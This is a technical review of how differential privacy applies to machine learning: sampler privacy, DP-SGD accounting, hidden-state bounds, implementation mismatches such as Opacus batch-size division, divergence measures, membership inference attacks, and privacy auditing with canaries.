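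With epsilon = 1, a total variation distance of 0.01, which may be good enough for statistics, adds 0.037 to delta. To add no more than 0.00001, the distance must be below 0.0000027. If the distance starts at no more than 1 and halves every 100 steps, reaching 0.01 takes about 660 steps and reaching 0.0000027 takes about 1,850. The extra computing is modest, but the analyst has to prove this rate for every possible dataset, so convergence checks on the hospital's own data are not enough.

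Bertazzi and colleagues prove that if sampling is private but the posterior is not, the sampler must be inaccurate on some dataset. For example, suppose that at epsilon = 1 the posterior is private only with a delta above 0.1, while the sampler achieves a delta of 0.00001. Then the sampler's output distribution differs from the posterior by more than 2.7% in total variation on at least one dataset. They conclude that analysts should design the model and the sampler together.

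Analysts often publish an average over many MCMC steps instead of a single draw. As the number of steps grows, this average approaches the exact posterior average, so it needs added noise. Bertazzi and colleagues scale the noise to the largest change one record can make in the exact average, plus twice the likely error of the MCMC average. In the example with 99 measurements between −1 and 1, replacing a record changes the posterior mean by at most 0.02. If the MCMC error is almost always below 0.005, Laplace noise of scale 0.03 gives epsilon = 1, with a small delta for the runs in which the error is larger.

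Some samplers have privacy guarantees that don't depend on proving convergence. The *unadjusted Langevin algorithm* moves the parameters a short distance in the direction that raises the posterior density, then adds Gaussian noise. If one record changes the gradient of the log-posterior by at most c, publishing every step gives a Rényi divergence of order α of at most αTc²/4, where T is the number of steps times the step size. For logistic regression with feature vectors of length at most 1, c = 1 when one record is removed. With a step size of 0.001, epsilon at delta = 0.00001 is about 3.6 after 1,000 steps and 13 after 10,000.

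Bertazzi and colleagues also prove a bound that does not grow with the number of steps when only the final step is published. Earlier bounds of this kind required a posterior with a single, regular peak or grew with the size of the parameter space. But the new bound depends on the combined gradient of all the records. With 1,000 records, a standard normal prior and small steps, it is about 6 million times α, compared with α/2 for an exact draw. The privacy loss therefore stays finite however long the sampler runs, but the bound is far too large to use as a guarantee.

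*Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* saves time by calculating each step from a random batch of records. Wang and colleagues showed in 2015 that it is differentially private without modification if the steps are small enough. Bertazzi and colleagues give bounds for its full path and for its final step. The bound for the full path falls with the square of the batch size, but the bound for the final step does not, in general, improve with larger batches or more data. They leave open how much larger batches or more data actually help.

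## Random seeds and added noise in neural network training

A new seed gives a training run different starting weights and a different data order. If changing the seed alters the final weights more than removing one record does, the seed's randomness might seem to hide that record without added noise.

### Comparing seeds with records

Hyland and Tople (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Intrinsic Privacy of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, tested this idea with logistic regression and small neural networks with one hidden layer. They used four tasks: telling planes from birds, telling handwritten 3s from 5s, predicting income from census data, and classifying forest cover. For each task, they made 50 to 100 versions of the dataset, with any two differing in one record, and trained on them with many seeds.

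Changing the seed almost always moved the weights further than changing a record. To calculate an epsilon, they treated training as if it added Gaussian noise. They used the standard deviation of the weights across seeds as the noise level, and the largest distance between two models trained with the same seed on neighbouring datasets as the sensitivity. For logistic regression, they could also use a proven upper bound on this distance. They set delta to one divided by the square of the number of records.

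| Task | Logistic regression, proven sensitivity | Logistic regression, measured sensitivity | Neural network, measured sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planes and birds | 23.1 | 4.2 | 66 |
| Handwritten digits | 18.2 | 4.2 | 66 |
| Income | 9.8 | 2.1 | 87 |
| Forest cover | 4.0 | 1.3 | 43 |

The neural networks have very large epsilons even though changing the seed moved their weights further than changing a record did. In the income network, for example, each of the 817 weights has a standard deviation of about 0.29 across seeds. If these variations are independent, two runs with different seeds typically end about 11.6 apart, while the largest shift from changing a record was 3.9. But most of the distance between runs is in directions unrelated to the record's shift. Along the direction of that shift, the standard deviation is only 0.29, so the shift is 13.5 standard deviations and easy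 to detect.

Hyland and Tople calculated epsilon with the older rule for Gaussian noise, whose proof covers only values below 1. They therefore treat larger values as a comparison of the record's effect with the seeds' effect. For the income network, the exact condition would give an epsilon of about 170 instead of 87.

The estimates also assume that seeds vary the weights equally in every direction. Suppose a model has two weights, and seeds give the first a standard deviation of 1 and the second a standard deviation of 0.01. A record that shifts the second weight by 0.1 moves it by ten standard deviations, so an observer can almost always detect the record. Pooling the two weights, as Hyland and Tople's method does, gives a standard deviation of about 0.7 and suggests that the observer would be right only 53% of the time. They checked whether each weight looked normally distributed, and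 most did, but this check would not reveal that some weights vary much less than others.

They proposed using the variation from random seeds to reduce the noise a private method must add. For logistic regression at epsilon = 1, this recovered 0.03% to 6.5% of the accuracy lost to noise when they used the proven sensitivity, and 2.5% to 36% when they used the measured sensitivity. They state that their results are not a privacy guarantee. In logistic regression, some of the variation also comes from the starting weights, whose effect disappears with longer training.

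### Datasets and outputs that nobody tested

Suppose a training script drops any class with fewer than ten records. If a dataset has 50 records of each class, leaving one out may change the model so little that the variation between seeds hides the change. If another dataset has exactly ten records of a rare disease, leaving one of them out removes the disease from the model's possible answers, whatever the seed. Experiments on the first dataset would not reveal this effect.

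Even for a dataset that researchers have tested, the probability of rare outputs is hard to estimate. Hyland and Tople's estimates of the standard deviation settled after about 40 seeds, but a stable standard deviation gives little information about events that happen once in a million runs. If an event never occurs in n runs, one can conclude with 95% confidence only that its probability is below about 3/n. Ruling out a probability above 0.00001 therefore takes about 300,000 runs. Delta for the forest data was 7 × 10^−12, and ruling out a probability above that would take about 430 billion runs. Hyland and Tople compared about 20,000 logistic regressions on these data, so their claim about such rare events depends on the assumption that the noise is normally distributed.

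### Leave-one-out distinguishability

A record's effect on a model's predictions is easier to measure than its effect on hundreds or millions of weights. Ye and colleagues introduced leave-one-out distinguishability, a measure based on predictions. Estimating it by retraining requires training many models for each record, so they approximate the network with a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any set of inputs are jointly normal.

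A very wide network with random starting weights behaves almost exactly like a Gaussian process. The network's design determines a kernel K, which gives the covariance between the predictions for any two inputs. Suppose the training inputs D have labels y, with label noise of variance s². The process's predictions for a set of queries Q then have

mean: K_QD (K_DD + s²I)⁻¹ y

covariance: K_QQ − K_QD (K_DD + s²I)⁻¹ K_DQ.

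Calculating these with and without the record gives two normal distributions, and the KL divergence between them has a simple formula. For example, let a record have label 1 and a kernel value of 1 with itself, and let s² = 0.1. The table shows the model's prediction for this record when it is the only record and when there is one other, whose kernel value with it is 0.9.

| Other training record | Average prediction with the record | Average prediction without it | KL divergence |
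|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 0 | 1.16 |
| Similar, with the same label | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| Similar, with label −1 | 0.50 | −0.82 | 3.58 |

A similar record with the same label makes the target harder to detect, and one with the opposite label makes it easier.

Ye and colleagues tested the approximation on 90 records, using fully connected networks trained on pictures of cars and planes. For each record, they compared 50 networks trained with it to 50 trained without it. When a membership inference attack worked well against the Gaussian process for a given record, it also tended to work well against the real networks. The Gaussian process also predicted the changes in average output seen in retraining better than influence functions did. Training the networks took 100 GPU hours, while the Gaussian process calculations took 40 GPU minutes.

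The calculation is fast enough to allow a search for the query that reveals the most about a record. That query was the record itself, and querying more inputs revealed almost nothing further. This is because the privacy loss of a posterior draw depends on the sampled function only through the likelihood it gives the record, and in a Gaussian process that likelihood depends only on the prediction for the record's own input. In trained networks, the most revealing query was the record or a slightly altered version of it.

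They also found that smooth activation functions such as GeLU leak more than ReLU, both in the Gaussian process and in trained networks.

A Gaussian process gives a Bayesian posterior for an infinitely wide network, not the distribution that random seeds produce in a real one, so researchers have to check the approximation's accuracy for other networks by experiment. Ye and colleagues' measure covers only particular datasets and assumes an observer who sees only predictions, while privacy analyses of training usually assume one who sees the weights. Ye and colleagues consider Rényi differential privacy, as its order approaches 1, the version of differential privacy closest to their measure.

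### When a record changes the spread

A record can change how much a model's predictions vary between training runs without changing their average. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) study such effects by comparing the distribution of a measurement, such as the model's prediction for one input, with and without the record in the training data. They call the difference between the two distributions the record's *distributional influence*. It can be measured as the change in mean or variance, or as the Wasserstein distance, which is how far probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

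In a small regression, removing one data point barely moved the average prediction but made predictions vary much more between runs. Some handwritten digits also had this kind of effect, which retraining confirmed.

An observer can use a change in the spread of predictions to guess whether a record was in the training data. Suppose a prediction is normally distributed with mean 0 whether or not the record is included, but its standard deviation is 1 with the record and 3 without it. An observer who guesses that the record was present whenever the prediction is within 1.57 of zero is right 74% of the time. Comparing only the average predictions would not reveal the record's influence.

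To avoid retraining, Mlodozeniec and colleagues differentiate through each training run to estimate how its final weights would change if the record counted for less. Repeating this for many seeds gives an approximate sample of the models that retraining would produce. For a network that predicts the strength of concrete, this sample was closer to the retrained models than the original models were. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, influence functions approximate this method after long training, even when the loss has many minima.

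These estimates describe typical changes and do not bound the privacy loss. A small Wasserstein distance is also not enough for differential privacy. If a model always predicts 0.500 when trained with a record and 0.501 when trained without it, the Wasserstein distance between the predictions is 0.001, but no finite epsilon satisfies the definition of differential privacy.

Other attribution studies measure different things. *MAGIC* (2025) predicts how one particular model would have turned out with different training data, rather than how a newly trained model would behave on average. This compares two fixed models, so it gives no epsilon. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026) deletes groups of training images that seem to matter most to an image generator, then retrains. This changes the distribution of models more noticeably than deleting the same number of random images does, but a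 single image may have much less effect than a group.

### How DP-SGD limits a record's effect

DP-SGD limits each record's effect in advance, for every dataset. Each training step has four parts:

1. Include each record in the batch independently, with probability p.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss for each record in the batch, and shrink any gradient longer than a cap C to length C.
3. Add up the gradients, then add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σC to every coordinate.
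4. Multiply the result by the learning rate and subtract it from the weights.

Yu, Kamath and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent*, write out the leave-one-out pair for a single step. Let v be the sum of the other records' gradients and g the target record's gradient. Without the target, the noisy sum has a normal distribution centred on v. With it, the centre is v with probability 1 − p and v + g with probability p. The cap limits the length of g to C, whatever the record, the other data or the current weights, so the sensitivity does not have to be measured.

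For this pair, the Rényi divergence of order 2, with the target included in the first dataset, is at most

ln(1 + p²(e^(1/σ²) − 1)).

With σ = 1, this is 1 if every step uses every record, but only 0.00017 if p = 0.01. Random batches therefore provide much of the protection, as long as the observer doesn't know which records each batch contained.

Later steps depend on the weights from earlier steps, so a record can also affect the gradients of other records. Composition accounts for this effect by treating the weights after every step as published. The bound on a step holds for any current weights, so the analyst can add up the bounds. After 1,000 steps with σ = 1 and p = 0.01, the divergence of order 2 is at most 0.17. Repeating the calculation at other orders and applying Mironov's conversion gives an epsilon of about 2.5 at delta = 0.00001. If every step used every record, the same calculation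 would give an epsilon of about 650.

The proof does not rely on the randomness of the starting weights, so these can be public. It also does not require two runs with the same noise to end with similar weights. One record may lead training to a very different model, but an observer who sees every step can learn about the record only through the noisy updates.

The noise reduces accuracy, but some minimum amount is needed. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (Ertan and van Dijk, 2026) considers a single pass through shuffled data, in which each record appears in one batch. The observer sees every update and looks for one that is unusually large in the direction of the record's gradient. With M updates, the largest noise value is typically about σ√(2 ln M) times the cap. If that value is less than the cap, the update that used the record tends to stand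 out.

For 1,000 updates, this happens when σ is below about 0.27. Their bound then implies that the observer can correctly tell whether a record is present at least 72% of the time, with equal error rates for present and absent records. Any valid epsilon at a very small delta must be at least about 0.96. Ertan and van Dijk find that noise at the threshold already reduces accuracy substantially in realistic training. They attribute this limit to the assumption that the observer sees every update, not to DP-SGD itself.

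### Publishing only the final model

Most developers publish only the final weights. A *hidden-state analysis* bounds what those weights reveal to an observer who does not see the earlier steps. It can give a much smaller privacy loss if a record's early influence gradually fades while training continues to add noise.

Suppose a model has one weight. Each step multiplies it by 0.99, adds a contribution of at most 1 from each record and then adds Gaussian noise. In the worst case, a record contributes 1 every time, so its total effect is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, which never exceeds 100. The noise also accumulates, and its variance approaches about 50 times that of one step. The Rényi divergence depends on the squared effect divided by the variance, so it levels off at 199 times the divergence of a single step.

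| Steps | Divergence for the whole path, in single steps | Divergence for the final weight, in single steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 100 | 92 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 199 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 199 |

A similar argument works for some real models with a convex loss. A convex loss has no separate valleys. If its gradient also changes smoothly, a small enough gradient step never moves two sets of weights further apart, so later noise can hide an earlier difference. If the loss is *strongly convex*, meaning it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere, each such step brings the two sets of weights closer together, as the factor of 0.99 does in the example.

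*Mixing Times and Privacy Analysis for the Projected Langevin Algorithm* (Bravo, Flores-Mella and Guzmán, 2025) summarises the earlier results. For smooth, strongly convex losses, the Rényi bound approaches a constant exponentially fast. For losses that are smooth and convex but not strongly convex, Jason Altschuler and Kunal Talwar showed in 2022 that the bound stops growing if the algorithm keeps the weights within a bounded region.

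Bravo and colleagues extend the second result to convex losses whose gradients can change more abruptly. The bound again levels off, but at a higher value. For losses with sharp corners, their method gives no improvement over composition, however large the dataset, because a gradient step can move two close weights further apart. For example, if the loss is the absolute value of the weight and the step size is 0.1, weights of 0.001 and −0.001 move to −0.099 and 0.099, so their difference grows from 0.002 to 0.198. Their bound is the best their method can give, so a better one would need a different method. They did not prove that the final weights reveal as much as the whole path.

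Neural network losses are generally not convex, but Bravo and colleagues credit Shahab Asoodeh and Mario Diaz with a 2023 bound that levels off even without convexity. Chien, Chen and Li (2026), in *Privacy Amplification in Differentially Private Zeroth-Order Optimization with Hidden States*, study a method that estimates slopes by comparing the loss at nearby weights instead of calculating gradients. The method needs much less memory than DP-SGD, and other researchers have used a private version to fine-tune models with more than 60 billion parameters.

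In that method, noise along the chosen update directions costs the least accuracy, but existing hidden-state proofs need noise in every direction. Chien and colleagues combine the two types of noise. For smooth convex losses, their bound stops growing after a number of steps of order

Rn√d/(KΔ),

where R is the radius of the region allowed for the weights, n the number of records, d the number of weights, K the number of directions per step and Δ the cap. With 10,000 records, a million weights, 100 directions and R = Δ = 1, this is about 100,000 steps, ignoring constants. Many fine-tuning runs would end before then, and composition would do just as well. For non-convex losses, they calculate the bound numerically. It still requires smooth losses and weights confined to a bounded region.

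### A separate loss for each record

DP-SGD's standard analysis assumes that every record's gradient reaches the cap at every step. In practice, a record's gradient often shrinks as the model learns to predict that record. In the example with σ = 1 and p = 0.01, a gradient one-tenth as long as the cap reduces a step's order-2 divergence by a factor of about 170.

Yu and colleagues add up each record's privacy losses using its actual gradient lengths along one training run. For a model trained on CIFAR-10 pictures, the resulting epsilons ranged from 1.0 to 7.8, and about 35% of the pictures had the worst-case value of 7.8. For a model trained on handwritten digits, only about 3% of the records reached the worst case. Records that the model predicted badly had larger epsilons. Cats, the CIFAR-10 class with the lowest accuracy, had an average epsilon 44% higher than cars, the class with the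 highest.

Calculating a gradient for every record at every step would take a lot of computation, so they measured the gradients' lengths only a few times per pass through the data and rounded them. In tests, the estimated epsilons had a correlation above 0.99 with the exact ones. Rounding cut the privacy calculations on CIFAR-10 from more than seven hours to less than three seconds.

These epsilons are valid only for the path that training took. Suppose a record's gradient stays near zero in 99% of runs and at the cap in the other 1%. After a typical run, the method would report an epsilon near zero, although before training the record had a 1% chance of much greater exposure. Read literally, the guarantee is even weaker, because it applies only to outputs that follow the exact path observed. The noise is continuous, so any such path has probability zero with or without the record, and the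 inequality holds for every epsilon.

Each record's epsilon, like the running totals in Feldman and Zrnic's method, is safe to show to the record's owner but not to others. Yu and colleagues say the analyst can also publish noisy summaries of these epsilons. On handwritten digits, the average published with differential privacy at epsilon = 0.1 was 0.681, and the true average was 0.686.

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Gradients Look Alike*, remove the dependence on a single path. They bound the per-instance loss, which applies to one dataset and one record, by averaging over the models that training could produce. The last step, for example, contributes

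1/((α − 1)m) · ln E[exp((α − 1)mD)],

where D is the step's Rényi divergence of order α, which depends on the weights before the step. The average E is over training runs, and the analyst chooses m > 1. Earlier steps have similar terms with higher orders.

A small m makes the orders grow too quickly. With m = 2, an order that starts at 8 exceeds 7,000 after ten steps. Thudi and colleagues set m to three times the number of steps, which keeps that order below 11 in long runs. But a large m gives great weight to bad runs. Suppose the worst-case divergence for all of training is 1 at order 8, spread evenly over the steps. If the last step reaches its worst case in only 1% of runs and reveals nothing in the others, that step still contributes about 78% of its worst case.

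The researchers estimated these averages from ten training runs. Ten runs would miss an event that occurs in 1% of runs about 90% of the time. They argue that a few runs are enough, but their formula for the required number of runs appears to have an exponent with the wrong sign. The inequality in their proof implies that this number grows exponentially with the privacy loss. Their theorem is a valid per-instance bound, but the published figures are estimates of that bound.

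In the experiments on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, many records had much smaller privacy losses than the worst case, some by more than a factor of ten. Correctly classified records had smaller losses on average. Most of the improvement came in the second half of training, and the new analysis gave worse bounds than the standard one for the first few steps. These results don't lower the epsilon that DP-SGD can guarantee for every dataset. Lowering it would require a bound on the average losses for datasets nobody has trained on.

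### When the code differs from the analysis

A privacy proof for DP-SGD applies only if the code runs the mechanism in the proof. According to Ertan and van Dijk, most implementations shuffle the data and divide it into batches, but report the epsilon for independent sampling. Shuffling is faster and keeps batches the same size, but its provable guarantee is weaker. Newer methods that assign each record to randomly chosen steps are almost as practical as shuffling, and their guarantees are closer to those of independent sampling.

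*Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes another mismatch. The standard proof covers the noisy sum of gradients, but many programs then divide this sum by the batch size. Dividing by a constant chosen in advance is post-processing and does not weaken the privacy guarantee. But if the divisor depends on the number of records, adding a record changes the scale of the noise.

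Suppose each training step uses all the data and divides the noisy sum of gradients by the number of records. Going from 1,000 to 1,001 records then shrinks the noise by 0.1%. That change is impossible to notice in one weight, but an observer who knows the other records can subtract their gradients and measure the noise across every weight. With a million weights, the noise scale alone lets the observer guess correctly whether the extra record was used 76% of the time after one step. If σ = 10, the standard analysis puts the limit on correct guesses at 52%. With 50,000 records, the change in scale is so small that the limit stays at about 52%.

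Wang and colleagues examined the code of Opacus, Meta's library for DP-SGD. Version 0.13.0 divides the noisy gradient sum by the actual size of the batch, versions 0.14 to 1.4 by its expected size, and versions 1.5.0 to 1.5.4 by the expected size rounded down. With rounding, adding one record leaves the divisor unchanged for most datasets but changes it by more for a few. With a sampling probability of 0.01, going from 12,799 to 12,800 records changes the divisor from 127 to 128, which shrinks the noise by almost 0.8%. Across a million weights, an observer who can isolate the noise would detect this change almost every time. A test on a dataset of 12,750 records would find no difference, because adding or removing one record leaves the divisor at 127.

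When every step uses all the data, their analysis is exact and proves that such code can leak more than the standard guarantee allows. With random batches, their bound assumes an observer who also knows which records each batch contained, so a weaker bound does not by itself prove a larger leak. They therefore attacked the code of four published methods, three of which use Opacus, and measured leakage above the standard guarantee in all four. Because accurate tests require a lot of computation, they used small datasets, where the effect is strongest.

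## Measuring the difference with divergences and membership attacks

Leave-one-out studies usually reduce the difference between two output distributions, P and Q, to a single number, and the same procedure can look safe or dangerous depending on the measure used. In differential privacy, δ limits the *hockey-stick divergence*, which is the largest value of P(A) − e^ε·Q(A) over all sets A of outputs. Most leave-one-out studies use other measures.

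### Changes in predictions

The *memorisation score*, which Vitaly Feldman introduced, measures how much a record helps a model predict that record's own label. It is the probability of a correct prediction after training with the record, minus the probability after training without it. If a network labels an unusual picture correctly in 95% of runs with the picture and 5% of runs without it, the score is 0.9.

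A high score rules out a small epsilon. In this example, with delta = 0, any valid epsilon is at least ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. At epsilon = 1, no record can have a score above about 0.46.

A low score does not establish differential privacy for any epsilon, because it covers only one event. For example, a record could change a model's confidence in every run without changing the predicted label.

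Statisticians use a related property called *out-of-sample stability*, which an algorithm has if removing one training record rarely changes its prediction for a new data point by much. *Fast, Distribution-free Predictive Inference for Neural Networks with Coverage Guarantees* (Gao, Raskutti and Willet, 2023) points out that even algorithms that overfit badly can be stable in this sense. Its example is the nearest-neighbour method, which in its simplest form gives a new input the label of the most similar training record. With 1,000 records, removing a random one changes the prediction for a new input with probability at most 1/1,000.

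But this classifier consists of its training data, so publishing its parameters would publish every record. Someone who can only query it can still learn a person's label by entering that person's features. A classifier can therefore make stable predictions on new inputs and still reveal its training data, either through its parameters or through its predictions on the training records.

Conversely, if a mechanism releases its parameters with differential privacy, one record can have only a limited effect on the distribution of any prediction. *Beyond Data Splitting* (Cho and Awan, 2026) uses this limit to bound how often a private model's prediction sets miss the true answer, without setting aside data to calibrate them.

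### A procedure that sometimes prints a code

Suppose a patient's record contains a random 20-bit code, one of about a million possibilities. A procedure prints nothing in 999 out of 1,000 runs. In the remaining runs, it prints the patient's code if her record is in the data and a random code if it is not.

When the patient's code appears, it is about a million times likelier to have come from the data with her record, so the privacy loss is ln(2^20), or 13.9. The usual measures of the difference vary enormously:

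| Measure, with the record first | Value |
|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.001 |
| KL divergence | 0.014 |
| Rényi divergence of order 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Rényi divergence of order 2 | 7.0 |
| Rényi divergence of order 10 | 13.1 |
| Largest privacy loss | 13.9 |

The KL divergence is small because it multiplies a loss of 13.9 by a probability of 0.001. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation six times the record's effect has the same KL divergence, but its epsilon is only about 0.6 at delta = 0.00001. The code-printing procedure has no finite epsilon at that delta, because it prints someone else's code in about one run in 1,000 without the patient's record and never does so with it.

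For this pair of datasets, the procedure satisfies the definition with epsilon = 0 and delta = 0.001, because the hockey-stick divergence at epsilon = 0 is the total variation distance. If a hospital runs the procedure separately for each of its 10,000 patients, delta is still 0.001 for each patient, but the hospital prints the true codes of about ten of them.

In general, a procedure like this exposes an average of n·δ people. With 10,000 patients and a delta of 1/10,000, the hospital exposes one person on average, and the chance of exposing at least one is 63%. A delta of 10^−7 reduces that chance to 0.1%. Delta must therefore be far below one divided by the number of records. Swanberg and colleagues prove an upper limit on the probability that an attack on n people at once succeeds. The limit includes an added term of n·δ, so it rules out nothing once delta reaches 1/n.

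### Which bounds imply which

If a mechanism satisfies a pure epsilon bound, its Rényi divergence of every order is at most epsilon. A bound on the Rényi divergence at any order above 1 also bounds the KL divergence, and total variation is at most √(KL/2). Total variation bounds the change in the probability of any event, including a correct prediction, so it also bounds the memorisation score.

None of these implications holds in reverse without some loss. A guarantee with a positive delta limits total variation but not KL divergence. In the code example, the KL divergence is infinite when the dataset without the record comes first, even though epsilon is 0 and delta is 0.001.

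Bounding the KL divergence in both directions for every neighbouring pair gives a differential privacy guarantee, but usually a weak one. At epsilon = 1, a small KL bound guarantees a delta of about 0.57 times the bound. A bound of 0.014 guarantees only a delta of about 0.008, and guaranteeing a delta of 0.00001 would require a bound below about 0.000018.

KL divergence can still give a more limited guarantee. *Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training* (Ganesh, McMahan and colleagues, 2025) considers a company that wants to train a model on its own code without letting employees reconstruct trade secrets. The paper bounds the probability that an attacker reconstructs a secret, given the attacker's chance of guessing it beforehand. If that chance is at most one in 1,000 and the KL divergence between the output distributions for any two candidate secrets is at most 0.5, the attacker succeeds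 with probability at most about 13%. For Gaussian noise with that KL divergence, the exact limit is only 1.8%. The paper uses the looser KL bound because numerical errors made the exact calculation unstable in its setting.

### The leave-one-out membership game

If nobody can calculate the two output distributions, researchers can estimate the difference by attacking trained models. Ye, Maddi and colleagues (2021), in *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models*, describe a game in which the dataset D and the record z stay fixed and only the randomness of training varies. A leave-one-out attack on such a pair works as follows:

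1. Train many models on D and many on D∖z, each with a fresh seed.
2. Calculate a score for each model, such as its loss on z.
3. Estimate the distribution of the score in each group.
4. For a new model, divide the likelihood of its score under the first distribution by its likelihood under the second. Answer "yes" if the ratio exceeds a threshold.

According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test based on the same score detects more members at the same false positive rate. The test may still miss information in the model's weights that doesn't affect the score. In principle, an attacker could compare the likelihoods of all the weights, but estimating those likelihoods is not feasible for a neural network.

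Ye and colleagues compared several attacks on networks trained on Purchase100, a dataset of shopping records. The table shows how many of 500 training records each attack detected.

| Attack | Detected at about 5% false positives | Detected at about 30% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| One loss threshold for all records | 6.6% | 59.2% |
| Separate threshold for each record, from models trained on other data | 20.4% | 73.0% |
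| Leave-one-out attack | 81.6% | 96.8% |

The leave-one-out attack is much stronger because it assumes that the attacker knows every other training record. Ye and colleagues consider this assumption acceptable for an audit but often too strong for a real attacker. The attack also takes a lot of computation because each new record needs its own set of models trained without it. Leave-one-out distinguishability and the scores of Dorseuil and colleagues use approximations to avoid this retraining.

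### From error rates to a lower bound on epsilon

Rearranging the limit on an observer's guesses gives

ε ≥ ln((true positive rate − δ)/false positive rate).

Suppose an attack detects a record in 5% of the models trained on that record and raises a false alarm for 0.1% of those trained without it. If delta is negligible, epsilon is at least ln(0.05/0.001), or about 3.9. The same calculation for the attack's "no" answers gives a lower bound of only ln(0.999/0.95), or about 0.05, so an auditor would report 3.9.

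These rates are estimates from a finite number of models. *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* describes the usual correction, which replaces each error rate with the upper end of a Clopper–Pearson confidence interval. The correction can be large, because a false positive rate of 0.1% means very few false positives:

| Models per dataset | True positives | False positives | Lower bound on epsilon, 95% confidence |
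|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 1 | 1.9 |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 100 | 3.7 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 5.6 |

The last row shows a perfect attack. With 1,000 models per dataset, this method can never prove an epsilon above 5.6, even for a mechanism that publishes the record every time.

Auditors can get higher lower bounds on epsilon by assuming that the mechanism's error rates follow the curve for Gaussian noise, which describes DP-SGD closely. *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2024) uses this approach. Before any correction for sampling error, a true positive rate of 5% and a false positive rate of 0.1% imply that the record shifts the output by at least 1.45 standard deviations. This gives an epsilon of about 6.7 at delta = 0.00001, compared with 3.9 from the general rule. The higher figure is a fair test of a claim that the mechanism is as private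 as a certain amount of Gaussian noise. If a bug gives the output a different distribution, the true epsilon at that delta could be lower than 6.7.

### Attacks that also vary the other records

Most published attacks do not hold the rest of the dataset fixed. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) introduced the best known of these, the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA). The attacker trains models on many random datasets, some with the target record and some without it. The attacker then fits a normal distribution to the scores in each group and compares the likelihoods of the target model's score under the two distributions.

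Carlini and colleagues also changed how researchers judge attacks. They recommend reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, where LiRA detected about ten times as many members as earlier attacks. Overall accuracy can hide poor performance there. A simple attack that flags records with low loss was right 60% of the time on a network trained on CIFAR-10, but only 48% of the time among the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, which it ranks as the most likely members.

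"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" uses two hypothetical attacks to show why average accuracy misleads. One is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random for everyone else, while the other is right 50.05% of the time for every user. Both have an average accuracy of 50.05%. The best possible attack on the code-printing procedure has the same accuracy, so average accuracy has the same weakness here as the procedure's total variation distance of 0.001.

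*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that researchers still widely regard LiRA as the best attack at very low false positive rates when an attacker sees only a model's outputs. LiRA's success closely tracks the ratio of a model's test loss to its training loss, so developers can use that ratio as an easily computed warning sign.

LiRA tests whether an attacker could detect a record without knowing what else is in the dataset. Its true and false positive rates still give a valid lower bound on epsilon if the other records have the same distribution whether or not the target is included, because averaging the privacy inequality over datasets preserves it. But the bound can be much lower than the one for a particular dataset, since variation in the other records makes the target's effect harder to detect.

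In *Lost in the Averages*, Guépin, Krco and colleagues (2024) measured the risk to individual records using the same attack, first with the rest of the dataset varying and then with it fixed. In the fixed version, they replaced the target with another record instead of removing it. They measured risk by the AUC, the probability that the attack gives a higher score to a randomly chosen model trained with the record than to one trained without it. They counted records with an AUC above 0.8 as high-risk.

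For a generator of synthetic census records, 94% of the records that were high-risk in the fixed dataset looked low-risk when the other records varied. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the figure was 40%. Guépin and colleagues argue that the usual evaluation averages a record's risk over many datasets. A record can stand out in one dataset and have several close matches in another, which leaves few records with an average risk above a high threshold.

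They also tested a stronger attacker who knew the rest of the dataset. In the fixed version, this knowledge raised the mean AUC from 0.60 to 0.79. It did not help when the other records varied, because knowing one dataset reveals little about a model trained on another.

### Choosing the worst case for an audit

A privacy audit tests a claimed epsilon by attacking the mechanism. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett, 2025) describes the classic method, which runs the mechanism repeatedly on two neighbouring datasets. For any mechanism with pure differential privacy, there is some pair of datasets for which the method's lower bound on epsilon approaches the true value as the number of runs grows. But the auditor has to find that pair, and useful estimates take hundreds or thousands of training runs.

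Auditors therefore insert *canaries*, which are records designed to be easy to detect. A canary might be a picture with a wrong label. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) optimises every pixel of the canary pictures by gradient descent. If the auditor can interfere with training directly, the canary can be a gradient instead of a record. A common choice is a gradient that has the maximum length DP-SGD allows and changes only one of the model's parameters.

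The replacement audits of Pradhan and colleagues showed that more realistic canaries tend to give weaker tests. The strength of a test also depends on what the auditor can see. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) obtained estimates that nearly matched the proven epsilon on ordinary datasets, but only when the auditor saw every update during training. This access lets the auditor treat each step as a separate test and combine the results with a composition theorem, so two training runs are enough. The method also exposed bugs that earlier audits had missed.

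### Auditing in a single run

Training a large model even twice may cost too much. In 2023, Thomas Steinke and colleagues proposed an audit that needs only one training run. The auditor prepares many canaries and flips a coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data. After training, the auditor guesses which canaries were included and can skip any they are unsure about.

Under pure differential privacy, each guess is right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), regardless of the other coin flips. If 90 of 100 guesses are right, ε is at least 1.6 with 95% confidence. Even if all 100 are right, the lower bound on ε at the same confidence is only 3.5.

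A later version by Saeed Mahloujifar and colleagues groups the canaries into small sets and includes one from each. The auditor then guesses which canary was included from each set. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) describes both procedures and notes that the later one gives better estimates.

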